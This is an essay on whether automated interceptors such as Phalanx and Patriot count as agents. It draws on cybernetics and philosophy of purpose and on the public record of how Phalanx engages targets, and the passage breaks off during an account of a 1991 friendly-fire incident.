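# Whether automated interceptors such as Phalanx and Patriot count as agents

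## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

An automated interceptor is a weapon that detects an incoming missile, aircraft or shell, works out whether it is a threat and shoots at it, in some modes with no further human decision. Examples include Phalanx, a gun on warships, and Patriot, a ground-based missile system. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, report that at least 89 armed forces use air defences of some kind. Automated interceptors are hard to classify as either agents, which act in pursuit of a goal, or tools, whose effects depend on a user's decision at each use.

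On 30 January 2024 a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, came within a nautical mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down (Ziezulewicz, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, officials told Liebermann and Bertrand (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). Houthi cruise missiles probably fly at around 1,100 kilometres an hour (Tollast, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, 2024). At that speed eight miles take about forty seconds and the last mile takes five. Official reports left it unclear whether the missile was heading for the Gravely, according to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024).

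Suppose the gun was in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a human stops it. Five seconds might be enough for a sailor to reach a switch, but it is hardly enough to study the track (the system's running record of one detected object's position, speed and assigned class) and decide what to do. So the gun fired at a particular object that no person had decided to shoot. One can say that the gun acted, or that the only ones who acted were the people who built a very fast mechanism, put it on a ship and switched it on. The question is which description is right, or whether both are.

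The US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* describes Phalanx as a defence against anti-ship missiles that have already got through the fleet's other defences. Kunstmann (2025), writing for the US Navy in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, explains that weapons of this class are automated because the threat is seconds away and people react too slowly. Phalanx's designers made it a standalone system, and the Navy has since adapted it for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

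Patriot protects a larger area than Phalanx, against a wider mix of threats. The US Army began developing it in the 1960s to shoot down aircraft. In January 1991 it destroyed an Iraqi Scud, becoming the first air defence system to destroy a hostile tactical ballistic missile, according to the Army's account in a Congressional Research Service report (2026). It is now Ukraine's main defence against ballistic missiles, according to the military analyst Rob Lee in Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026). It also defends against cruise missiles. Friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace, so it is very important to identify each radar track correctly. Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, where a human must authorize each shot, or in an automatic mode.

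### A thermostat and its vocabulary

A wall thermostat can illustrate most of the terms in this dispute. Suppose one is set to 20 degrees in a room at 17. It measures the air temperature, switches the boiler on, and switches it off again when the reading is a little above 20. This is a feedback loop, in which the device's output changes the room and the changed room supplies its next input. A toaster on a timer has no such loop, and heats for two minutes whether the bread is frozen or already burnt. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the boiler for longer. It therefore shows goal-directed behaviour in a minimal sense, because it keeps moving towards one outcome from different starting points and despite disturbance.

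A policy is the rule that maps what a system senses to what it does. A thermostat's policy might be to switch the boiler on below 19.5 degrees, switch it off above 20.5, and leave it as it is in between. AI researchers write this as π(s) = a, where s is what the system senses (here the temperature and whether the boiler is running) and a is the action. Anything that responds to its surroundings has a policy in this sense, so having one is not evidence of agency. Two systems can have the same policy but arrive at each action in completely different ways.

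The action space is the set of all actions open to a system. The thermostat's is {on, off}. A gun's is infinite, since it can point at any angle within its arc, but its designers limited it to turning, firing and holding fire. A person who has to keep a room warm has an open-ended action space. They can shut the window, put on a jumper, ring the landlord or move house, and nobody listed these options beforehand.

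A planning horizon is how far ahead a system compares the consequences of its possible actions. A thermostat's horizon is zero because it only reads a temperature and closes a switch. An observer can easily misjudge a system's horizon. Suppose a heating controller starts the boiler at six so that the room is warm at seven. If it simulates several start times and picks the cheapest that works, its horizon is at least an hour. If an engineer typed "start at six" into a table, its horizon is zero, because the engineer did the planning. The two controllers behave identically until something changes that the engineer did not allow for, such as a new boiler that heats the room in half the time.

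A system plans only if it compares what would result from different actions it could take. A gun that aims at where a missile will be a second from now is predicting the missile's path, but that prediction alone isn't planning.

Last, a self-model is a system's representation of itself as a thing in the world, which it uses in choosing actions. The thermostat has none, because nothing inside it represents the thermostat. A controller that stored the fact that its own sensor reads a degree too high, and corrected for it, would have a minimal self-model, though it is debatable whether a calibration figure counts as one. A controller that represented the possibility of somebody unplugging it, and chose its actions partly on that basis, would have the kind of self-model that worries people.

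Those who doubt that interceptors are agents say that they lack long-horizon planning, self-modelling and an open-ended action space. Interceptors do seem to have a goal. Phalanx keeps adjusting its fire towards an incoming missile as the missile moves, and it is natural to say that the gun is trying to hit it. But a thermostat has a goal in the same sense, so anyone who counts Phalanx as an agent because it has a goal has to count the thermostat too, or explain why it doesn't qualify. The doubters' list, however, may exclude too much. A frog snapping at flies plans very little and, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't have much of a self-model, yet plenty of people would call it an agent.

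AI researchers care whether interceptors are agents because many of the dangers they worry about come from systems that plan far ahead and pursue a goal by any available means. Some hope that limited systems that are not agents could provide defence, an idea close to Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. Interceptors look like a working example of such a system.

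Whether Phalanx is an agent is a separate question from whether it is conscious. A company pursues goals and plans years ahead, yet few people think the company itself has experiences, while a fully paralysed patient may be conscious but unable to act. Agency is also separate from moral responsibility. A dog that steals food is an agent on most accounts, but few people would hold it morally responsible. An officer who switches a gun to automatic and leaves the room may be to blame for what it hits, despite making no decision about that target, and calling the gun an agent would not excuse the officer.

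### What weapons writers mean by "autonomous"

Military vocabulary doesn't settle whether these weapons count as agents. People who write about them argue constantly over which are autonomous, but that doesn't answer the question, mainly because "autonomous" can refer to several things. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguish three: how complex the machine is, how it relates to the human in charge, and which task it performs.

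The terms "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" describe degrees of complexity in machines, which Scharre and Horowitz illustrate with thermostats. An old mechanical thermostat is automatic because it responds to its surroundings in a simple, fixed way, as a tripwire does. A programmable thermostat is automated because it follows more complex rules. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could infer directly from the code, such as a thermostat that learns the household's habits. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that there are no clear boundaries between these degrees. They also mention people who reserve "autonomous" for things with intelligence and free will, but consider that definition of little help.

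Roboticists distinguish automated from autonomous machines differently. Bode and Watts cite Alan Winfield, for whom an automated machine runs through a fixed sequence of actions, while an autonomous one chooses its next action based on its sensors. By that definition a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous, though Winfield says it is still not very smart. A mechanical thermostat would seem to qualify too, although it sits at the bottom of Scharre and Horowitz's scale. In Bode and Watts's own table, the functions of an air defence system's command module are automated if the module cannot depart from its programmed sequence, and autonomous if it selects among courses of action based on its sensor data. They add that people choose the word that suits them. "Automated" suggests more human control, and arms companies have a reputation for advertising autonomy to customers and playing it down at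 the United Nations. Similar interests shape official definitions of autonomous weapons.

The relation to the human in charge is easier to pin down. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, defines the levels in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Under manual control, human operators do most or all of the task. Under in-the-loop control the machine does part of the work, while humans keep certain key functions and make all or most of the decisions. Under supervisory control, also known as on-the-loop control, the machine runs every part of the operation. The humans set goals, watch what a computer reports to them and intervene when they think it necessary. Hawley keeps "autonomy" for what lies beyond that, where humans can neither guide the system nor intervene. By this standard Patriot in automatic mode is only "near-autonomous", because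 the crew can still overrule it. (He isn't strict about this: he also counts Patriot among the first American weapons with "lethal autonomy", by which he means little direct oversight.)

The value of human supervision depends on how much time the supervisors have to act. An engagement is the sequence from the decision to fire at a track to the check on whether the shot destroyed it. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the people watching a fast defensive system may be unable to stop a wrong engagement, though they can shut the system down before the next one.

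These levels describe who may stop what, not how the machine works inside. An interceptor can be switched from semi-automatic to automatic mode without changing its sensors or how it classifies tracks. That switch creates agency if agency means acting without instructions each time, but not if agency depends on inner workings such as planning or a self-model. Much of the disagreement about interceptors comes from using these two different definitions.

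Showing that an interceptor is not a tool does not show that it is an agent, since some things may be neither. In semi-automatic mode the interceptor is a tool, because it needs a human decision for each use. In automatic mode it no longer fits the definition of a tool, but neither does a landmine once it is buried, and hardly anyone thinks a landmine is an agent. Scharre and Horowitz observe that a mine and a toaster both run on simple switches with no human in the loop.

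### Which thing is supposed to be the agent

People who argue about whether "Patriot" is an agent are often talking about different objects. At least four candidates are available.

The smallest candidate is the interceptor missile in flight, which Phalanx lacks because its rounds don't steer after they leave the barrel. The missile uses feedback to steer towards a target, but it doesn't choose the target. Scharre and Horowitz treat homing weapons in general as an extension of the person who launches them, because the person chooses what to hit and the seeker corrects the aim. In Patriot's automatic mode, neither a person nor the missile makes that choice, though Hawley notes that an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

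The candidate agent is the interceptor system, meaning the whole gun or battery. Scharre and Horowitz argue that this is the proper unit for discussing autonomous weapons, and they include the munition, launcher, sensors, targeting process and communication links. It is also the most interesting candidate, because it selects a track and fires on it with no human inside its boundary. That boundary is easy to draw for Phalanx, but it is partly a matter of convention for a Patriot battery, which has a radar, a control station and separate launchers, and exchanges information with other batteries and a headquarters.

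Including the crew changes the answer, because a battery with its soldiers passes every test for agency. It can plan for next week, it knows that it is a battery and that an enemy may attack it, and it can respond to trouble in ways that no engineer listed, such as telephoning someone. But it passes because there are people in it, so we learn little about the machine from this.

The remaining candidate is the machine together with the engineers who designed it. Automated defences engage whatever meets criteria that humans wrote in advance, so one can say that those humans made the real decision about the missile years earlier, when they decided about a whole class of objects. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, makes the related point that even when a machine is out of contact with its operators, humans chose its mission and set its limits. The rules may even have been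 written for another weapon. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles. A group like this is an odd sort of agent, because some of its members worked on a different weapon and never had Patriot in mind, and none of the engineers is doing anything at the moment of firing.

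Whether the Gravely's gun planned depends on what we count as part of it. If we count only the mount on the deck, perhaps it didn't plan at all. If we include the crew, who sailed into the Red Sea knowing that missiles might come, then it certainly did. If we include the designers, there was a great deal of planning, all of it finished before the ship left port. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about that evening and still give opposite answers.

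The interceptor missile in flight is the simplest of the candidates that contain no people. It has a sensor, a way of steering and a target that it did not choose. It has a goal of its own only if chasing something is enough to have one.

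## The homing torpedo debate: is seeking a target enough for purpose?

Scientists and philosophers took up this question in the 1940s, usually with the example of a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship. The dispute grew out of anti-aircraft gunnery. During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor, a device that would use tracking data to calculate where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell could reach it. The project was not a success, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing a gap between the current state and an intended one. In gunnery the gap is between the aircraft and the exploding shells.

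The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth joined Wiener and Bigelow to write up the idea. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classified behaviour by what goes into a thing and what comes out of it, ignoring how it works inside. This method can put a cat and a machine in the same class even though they have very little in common internally.

### Sorting the torpedo

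Behaviour, for Rosenblueth and colleagues, is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. It is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as when someone throws a stone or a bird soars on the wind. A torpedo has a motor, so its behaviour is active. (A guided bomb with no engine, steering with its fins as it falls, seems to belong with the soaring bird. That is awkward, because it may home on its target just as well as the torpedo does.)

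"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". It defines a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. The paper admits that this is vague, but treats the idea of purpose as unavoidable because of how people act voluntarily. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses to drink but does not choose the sequence of muscle contractions, which follows automatically.

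Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) that only some machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move towards a final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but hitting something is not part of how the gun itself works, and anyone can fire it at random. They called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

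The paper restricts "teleological", an old word for explanation by goals, to purposeful behaviour that is corrected by signals from the goal while it is going on. Suppose a torpedo is heading 20 degrees away from the sound of a ship and turns towards the sound at half the remaining error per second. It starts by turning at 10 degrees a second and slows as the error shrinks. If the direction of the sound doesn't change, about 7 degrees remain after two seconds. This is negative feedback, because the correction always opposes the error.

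Feedback can also fail when it arrives late. If the same torpedo's rudder responds to readings more than about three seconds old, the torpedo swings further past the right heading each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-chasing machine that misses its goal because its swings grow in this way, and compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass to the mouth.

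A frog can't correct its strike at a fly, because the strike is over before a signal from the eye could change it. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful but non-teleological. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, which fits the frog only if seeing the fly beforehand counts as feedback. The homing torpedo corrects its course as it moves, so it meets their standard for teleological behaviour, which the frog's strike fails. Anyone who calls the frog an agent but not the torpedo needs a reason other than feedback.

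The last step is prediction. An amoeba only follows whatever it reacts to, but a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. They suspected that the nervous systems of rats and dogs could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be one of the differences between other mammals and people.

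A torpedo that steers toward wherever the noise is coming from now is on the amoeba's level. Interceptor missiles generally behave more like the cat, heading for where the target will be, though many do so with a rule that contains no forecast. Under this rule, the missile turns at a rate proportional to how fast the line from itself to the target is rotating (typically three to five times that rate). Sailors rely on the same geometry: if another ship gets closer and its bearing doesn't change, the two will collide. Rosenblueth and colleagues claimed to classify only behavior visible from outside, and by that standard the missile is predicting. But predicting isn't planning, so a high place in their scheme is no evidence of a planning horizon.

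The torpedo turns because of sound that has already reached it, so its target-seeking doesn't require the future to cause the present. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that goal-directedness is compatible with physical determinism.

### Taylor's complaint

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought that Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined purpose far too broadly. The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science printed his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder.

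Some of the damaging criticism concerned wording. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that under the 1943 definition, a static object "behaves" if other things move around it. An interceptor missile on display in a museum would therefore be behaving whenever a visitor walked past. He also noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues never defined "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. If a missile's motor fails and it drops into the sea, it ends up in a definite spatial relationship to the seabed, and the definition of a goal does not clearly rule the seabed out.

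One defence is that the seabed sent the missile no correcting signals, so there was no negative feedback. But Taylor restated negative feedback without mentioning goals, as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose that behaviour. On that wording even a swinging pendulum might qualify, since gravity pulls it back harder the further it swings. If the definition of feedback does mention goals, feedback can't be used to explain what a goal is.

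In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to practically everything in the original paper but hadn't said what he took purpose to be. One of their examples, which *The Things We Do* quotes, is a car chasing a man along a road. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human or mechanical sensors and controls are driving it.

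Their reply also separates a machine's purpose from its maker's. According to Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), they pointed out that somebody might design a weapon that was organised so as to kill innocent people, contrary to the designer's intentions. For example, an interceptor missile that steers towards the strongest source of heat in view will pursue an airliner if that source is the airliner's engine. It would pursue the airliner as persistently as it would a bomber, but it would be false to say that it was only carrying out its designers' purpose.

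In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he owed a definition, and he defined behaviour as purposeful when the one behaving wants something and believes the behaviour will help bring it about. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor wrote, we may say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

Taylor was right that the 1943 definition counts too many things as purposeful, but his own definition doesn't easily exclude the missile. If a man can believe something about a chair without thinking about it, it seems a missile turning towards a decoy flare could believe that the flare is an aircraft. The difference is that the missile's supposed belief only moves its fins, while the man's belief is connected to much else he thinks and does. If he saw a crack in the chair's leg, for example, he would sit somewhere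 else and warn a friend.

The same goes for the car. The two versions may look identical for a hundred metres, but a human driver might recognise the man as his brother and brake, or lose sight of him and wait outside his house. Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer that these are just more behaviours, which an observer could record like any others. I think that answer is correct, but it weakens their case considerably, because it means the torpedo resembles a person with a purpose only while the observer keeps the test narrow.

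### Empty skies and decoy flares

Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of science, raised two further difficulties in 1959 and returned to them in a 1963 book. In an example Tugby takes from the book, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat is surely after a mouse. But if having a goal means receiving signals from the goal, or ending up in some relation to it, the cat may not have one, because there may be no mouse.

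Like the cat, an interceptor missile can behave as if it had a target when there is none. Suppose a battery fires at a false track, like the non-existent ballistic missile that a Patriot unit's computers displayed in Iraq in 2003. The interceptor flies towards the predicted meeting point, and its seeker (the sensor in its nose) searches but finds nothing. Until then it may have done exactly what it would have done with a real target ahead. If a missile is seeking a target only when the target exists, then whether this one is seeking depends on whether there is an object many miles away that has not yet affected it.

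The natural repair is to say that the cat was after a mouse because it would have chased one had one appeared. But the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, so the same crouch fits many goals, which is Scheffler's other difficulty. The homing missile's behaviour also fits several goals, since it might be pursuing the bomber, the bomber's engine, any sufficiently hot object, or merely a state in which the heat falls on the centre of its sensor.

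Experiments can rule out some of these. If the missile follows a flare, it was not pursuing the bomber as such. If a small lamp fixed in front of the seeker made the missile fly straight on without correcting its course, it was not really pursuing hot objects out in the world either. The more such tests a simple missile undergoes, the more its goal narrows to a reading on its own sensor. "It seeks the bomber" would then be shorthand for "it keeps a reading centred, which ordinarily takes it to the bomber". A pilot who wanted to shoot down the bomber would be different, because keeping a lamp centred would not achieve the pilot's goal.

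On this view, saying that a missile seeks a bomber is more than shorthand if the missile can keep following the bomber when the signals it detects change, and can reject other things that produce the same signals. For example, it might compare a hot object's shape with an aircraft's, detect that a flare slows down too quickly, and return to the bomber after losing it. Each such ability rules out a rival description of what the missile seeks. Seeking a target is therefore a matter of degree, and a missile can do it to a considerable degree without wanting anything.

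This is much harder to turn into a strict definition. Tugby discusses counterexamples to "it would have reached the goal if the goal had been there". If the cat's owner always produced some salmon when a mouse appeared, the cat would never catch the mouse it was after. An aircraft might likewise carry a laser that burns out a missile's seeker the moment the missile turns towards it. The missile would never hit the aircraft, even though it was homing on it until the laser fired. One can add "provided nothing interferes", but then one has to define interference. No one could list every possible obstacle, and defining an obstacle as whatever stops the missile makes the claim empty.

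This matters less for missiles than for a general theory of purpose. An engineer can specify which manoeuvres and decoys a missile must cope with, and how often it must succeed, and then test it. Such a specification doesn't define seeking in general, but it makes "this missile seeks aircraft" a testable claim.

### Nagel's conditions

Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, tried to describe the kind of organisation that produces such behaviour, most fully in works of 1961 and 1979. Two of his conditions, plasticity and persistence, are now standard, and the thermostat meets both. A system is plastic if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances within some range.

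Some systems that aren't goal-directed also meet these conditions. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is plainly goal-directed, with a pendulum returning to rest, which plainly isn't. Yet the pendulum comes to rest at the same point wherever it is released, and returns there after a push.

Nagel's further condition, that the variables be independent, is meant to exclude the pendulum. In a goal-directed system, the quantity that is disturbed and the quantity that compensates must be able to vary separately when the mechanism connecting them is set aside. A pendulum's can't, because its distance from the vertical, its weight and the laws of mechanics together fix the force pulling it back. In an interceptor missile, the two quantities are the direction of the target and the angle of the fins, and physics allows any combination of them.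 If a technician crossed two wires, for example, the fins might turn right when the target was far to the left.

The missile meets the condition and the pendulum does not, which is the result most people want. But the condition depends on what we count as the connecting mechanism. A critic could say that the string and the weight are the pendulum's mechanism, and that cutting the string also lets the bob go anywhere. Nagel can reply that a cut pendulum is no longer a pendulum, whereas a missile with crossed wires is still a missile, though a faulty one. That seems right to me, but it assumes we already know what sort of thing each is.

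The independence condition does not solve Scheffler's problem of many goals either. A missile that meets the conditions of plasticity, persistence and independence with respect to the bomber usually meets them with respect to the bomber's heat too.

### Where the guidance comes from

Recent work still uses homing devices as examples. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) describe a torpedo moving through the sound field around a ship. If a current pushes it off course, it returns to a path towards the ship (persistence), and it can find such a path from any release point in the field (plasticity). Babcock and McShea borrow these two terms from Nagel and others, but treat them as hallmarks of goal-directed systems rather than a definition. They then ask what makes persistence and plasticity possible.

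In Babcock and McShea's account, the torpedo is guided by a field outside it, in this case sound. The torpedo needs its electronics, but they contain no information about where the ship is. The sound supplies that information, as sunlight does for a young sunflower turning through the day. Babcock and McShea hold that guidance always comes from some larger structure outside the thing guided, even in the hard cases of genes and human intentions.

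On this view the torpedo is literally goal-directed, just as a sunflower is. The view also undercuts a popular argument that a missile is a mere tool because its direction comes from outside. If Babcock and McShea are right, everything goal-directed gets its direction from outside, including people. False tracks are harder for their account to explain. A missile searching empty sky has no field from a target to guide it, so either it isn't seeking anything or some other field is guiding it, such as the intentions of the people who launched it. Babcock and McShea say something similar about a hammer, which has a function only inside the field of its user's intentions. But if the launching crew's intentions guide the missile in an empty sky, it looks much more like a tool than it does when it is following a bomber.

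Tugby better explains how a missile can have a goal when there is no target in the sky. He explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real power of a system, as fragility is of a glass, and that a power can be directed at a result that never happens. A missile would then have the power to home on aircraft even if it spent thirty years in a crate. It is less clear how this idea helps when a missile chases a flare, since we still have to find out whether its power is for reaching aircraft or for reaching heat.

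A different approach ties goals to staying alive. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama derive the norms that make error possible from the self-maintenance of autonomous systems. An interceptor missile does nothing to maintain itself, and it destroys itself when it succeeds. On their approach, following a flare would be a mistake by its designers' standards, but it is hard to see how it could be a mistake by the missile's own. A bee that dies after stinging still fits the approach, because it spent its life feeding and maintaining itself. Still, it seems odd to make survival a condition of having any goal, since a robot that repaired bridges for a century and never maintained itself would surely be trying to repair bridges.

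### Necessary or sufficient for agency

It seems better to say that goal-directed behaviour is not sufficient for agency. If persistent, plastic behaviour were sufficient, the torpedo, the sunflower and the thermostat would all be agents. One can accept that, and McShea and Babcock themselves question the sharp line between systems that can intend or seek and those that cannot. But anyone who accepts it needs another word for what separates a frog or a person from a thermostat, and people will then argue about whether that word applies to interceptors.

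An agent does not have to show persistence in every action. Tugby recalls Lowell Nissen's example of someone who really does mean to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. That person acts for a goal without persisting. But it is hard to see what it would mean to call something an agent if it could never adjust anything it did towards any outcome. This is a good reason for denying that a buried landmine is an agent. It explodes under pressure but does not adjust if the victim steps a foot to the left, whereas a homing missile would turn to follow its target.

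## Phalanx: a gun that finds, judges and fires by itself

Phalanx picks its own target, unlike a homing missile, which chases one that somebody else picked, but the bullets it fires can't steer. The idea dates from 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-designed missiles, and navies found that they had no good defence against such small, fast, low-flying weapons. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, General Dynamics adapted an army anti-aircraft gun for the job, giving it its own search radar, tracking radar and computers. The ship supplies electricity, cooling water and its own heading. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* describes Phalanx as the only close-in weapon in service that can do everything itself, from searching for a target to checking that it has been destroyed.

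### One engagement in order

The upper of the two antennas searches for targets. It turns 90 times a minute, so it scans each direction every two-thirds of a second. A missile at 300 metres per second (a little slower than sound) travels 200 metres between scans. When something appears, the computer starts tracking it. The distances below come from NavWeaps, and the times assume a missile flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second.

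| Distance from the ship | Time to impact | What Phalanx does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) | 62 seconds | The search radar detects the object and the computer starts a track |
| 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) | 31 seconds | The computer confirms the threat and its priority, and the tracking radar locks on |
| 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) | 12 seconds | The gun opens fire |

Between the first row and the second, the computer has to determine whether the track is a threat. NavWeaps lists three tests. First, the computer checks whether the object is getting closer, and discards anything outbound. Second, it checks whether the object could manoeuvre to hit the ship, which depends on the object's heading and speed, because a faster object needs more room to turn. A missile that can turn at ten times the force of gravity needs a circle of about 900 metres radius at 300 metres per second,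 but about 3.7 kilometres at twice that speed. Third, it checks whether the object's speed falls between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can adjust.

Phalanx doesn't check whether an object is friendly. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio challenge, but Phalanx doesn't recognise the answer, so a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship could look like a missile. The jet's safety depends on the crew, who choose when the gun is live and which speeds it will accept. They also load the magazine and choose the mode. The designers made one protective decision for the crew by adding software and mechanical stops that prevent the gun from firing into its own ship.

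Once the computer has confirmed a threat, the lower antenna tracks it closely and the gun aims ahead of it. An ordinary anti-aircraft gun can also fire at the point where the missile is predicted to be when the bullets arrive, but it doesn't measure how far they miss. Phalanx's radar tracks the outgoing bullets as well as the incoming missile. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it, which engineers call closed-loop spotting. If the bullets pass two metres to the left of a missile 1,000 metres away, the gap is about a tenth of a degree, so the gun moves that far to the right. This correction works whether wind, a worn barrel or a slightly crooked mount caused the miss.

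This is negative feedback of the kind Rosenblueth and colleagues described. Each bullet is like the frog's strike and can't be corrected once fired, but the stream as a whole can be, which makes it more like the torpedo.

The gun keeps firing until the computer judges that the target is destroyed. The computer infers this if the target vanishes from the radar because it has blown up or hit the sea, or if the target abruptly changes speed and direction as its airframe breaks up. The gun then moves to the next of up to six threats, or stops firing and goes back to searching. The computer therefore judges success by a change in a radar signal, much as a simple homing missile's goal can be no more than a reading on its own sensor.

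That describes automatic mode. A US Navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, also describes a manual mode, in which the computer identifies the threat and displays "recommend fire", and the operator fires the gun. Despite its name, manual mode is semi-automatic, because the machine still finds and judges the target. In automatic mode, the operator can override the gun and make it drop a target.

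Phalanx also has a standby mode, in which the gun does nothing. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was in standby when an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two missiles in 1987, killing 37 sailors.

### Four seconds of firing

A rough calculation shows how briefly the gun fires. Suppose it fires while the same missile closes from 1,500 metres to 300 metres. These illustrative ranges are close to published figures. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* gives a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres, and the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives a near limit of 300 metres.

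The missile covers those 1,200 metres in four seconds. At 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, the gun fires 300 rounds at it in that time. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous firing, or five such engagements. Sailors then have to reload, which took 10 to 30 minutes on the first version and takes under five on later ones.

The result depends heavily on the ranges assumed. The National Research Council rates the gun's effectiveness as low inside 500 metres, and stopping there cuts the useful firing time to 3.3 seconds, or 250 rounds. If the gun opens fire at two nautical miles, the range NavWeaps gives, and doesn't pause, it fires for about 11 seconds and uses more than half the magazine, much of it at a range where hits are unlikely. One possible reason for starting early is to give the feedback loop time to settle.

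The loop needs time to correct the aim. Ignoring air resistance, a bullet fired when the missile is 1,500 metres away meets it about 1.1 seconds later, and by then the gun has fired another 80 rounds. Yet NavWeaps states that the third bullet is usually on target. At 75 rounds a second, the third bullet leaves when the first has flown only about 30 metres, so the radar can't yet have measured where the first one passed the missile. Perhaps the radar can correct the aim from the first few metres of flight, or perhaps the first aim is usually very good. The claim may also overstate the gun's accuracy. The National Research Council reports that the gun deliberately scatters its shells to compensate for pointing errors, which would make little sense if the aim were that reliable.

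Hitting the missile may not be enough. The bullets are solid metal with no explosive. According to the National Research Council, only setting off the missile's own warhead works at short range. Wreckage from a missile broken up 300 metres away could still reach the ship in about a second.

### What it can do, remember and foresee

Phalanx's action space contains only a few kinds of action, though the gun can point in many directions. It can swing about 150 degrees to either side, and the current version can point anywhere from 25 degrees below the horizontal to 85 above. The system can fire, hold fire, stop firing and switch between threats. It fires continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, and from the second main version onwards it has matched the burst length to the target. It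 can't turn the ship, launch a decoy, radio an aircraft to ask who it is or call the captain.

Other software can do some of these things. The Navy's Ship Self-Defense System connects a ship's radars and weapons, and in its automatic setting it can fire guns or missiles, jam the incoming missile's radar, launch decoys or combine these. When Phalanx works under such a command system, that system controls its sensors and mode, according to FAS, so Phalanx can be a component of a larger system on some ships and a complete system on others.

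The track is a form of memory, because the computer needs more than one position to tell whether an object is approaching. While firing, the computer must also keep some record of the correction to its aim. None of the published descriptions mentions how much of a track the computer keeps, when it deletes the track, or whether it learns from one engagement to the next.

The planning horizon is harder to establish. Aiming about a second ahead is only prediction. Ranking several threats might involve planning, depending on how the computer does it. Suppose two missiles are approaching, one five seconds away and the other seven. A fixed rule such as "shoot the nearest in time" would set the order without comparing outcomes. A program that simulated both orders and chose the one more likely to stop both missiles would be planning several seconds ahead. NavWeaps reports only that "threat logic"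 sets the priorities and that the software may choose the best range for opening fire. The software could calculate that range or look it up in a table that an engineer filled in decades ago. Even if Phalanx does plan, its horizon is about a minute, because it has nothing to plan for until a missile appears.

Public descriptions of Phalanx don't give its formula for ranking threats or its normal speed limits, and FAS lists even the gun's range as classified. The public evidence therefore can't establish that Phalanx does no planning, although nothing in that evidence requires it to plan.

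The gun keeps some information about itself. It needs the location of its ship's structure to avoid shooting it, and it distinguishes its own bullets from the target. If a thermostat's calibration figure counts as a minimal self-model, this information probably does too. But no public account suggests that Phalanx represents the possibility of being switched off.

### The Missouri's bulkhead and the Navy's Intruder

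On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, American and British warships were shelling an Iraqi-held island when Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. The battleship USS Missouri had launched chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar and confuses missiles. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. The Missouri's executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through thin metal and a guest berth without hurting anyone, and the rest bounced off. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*.

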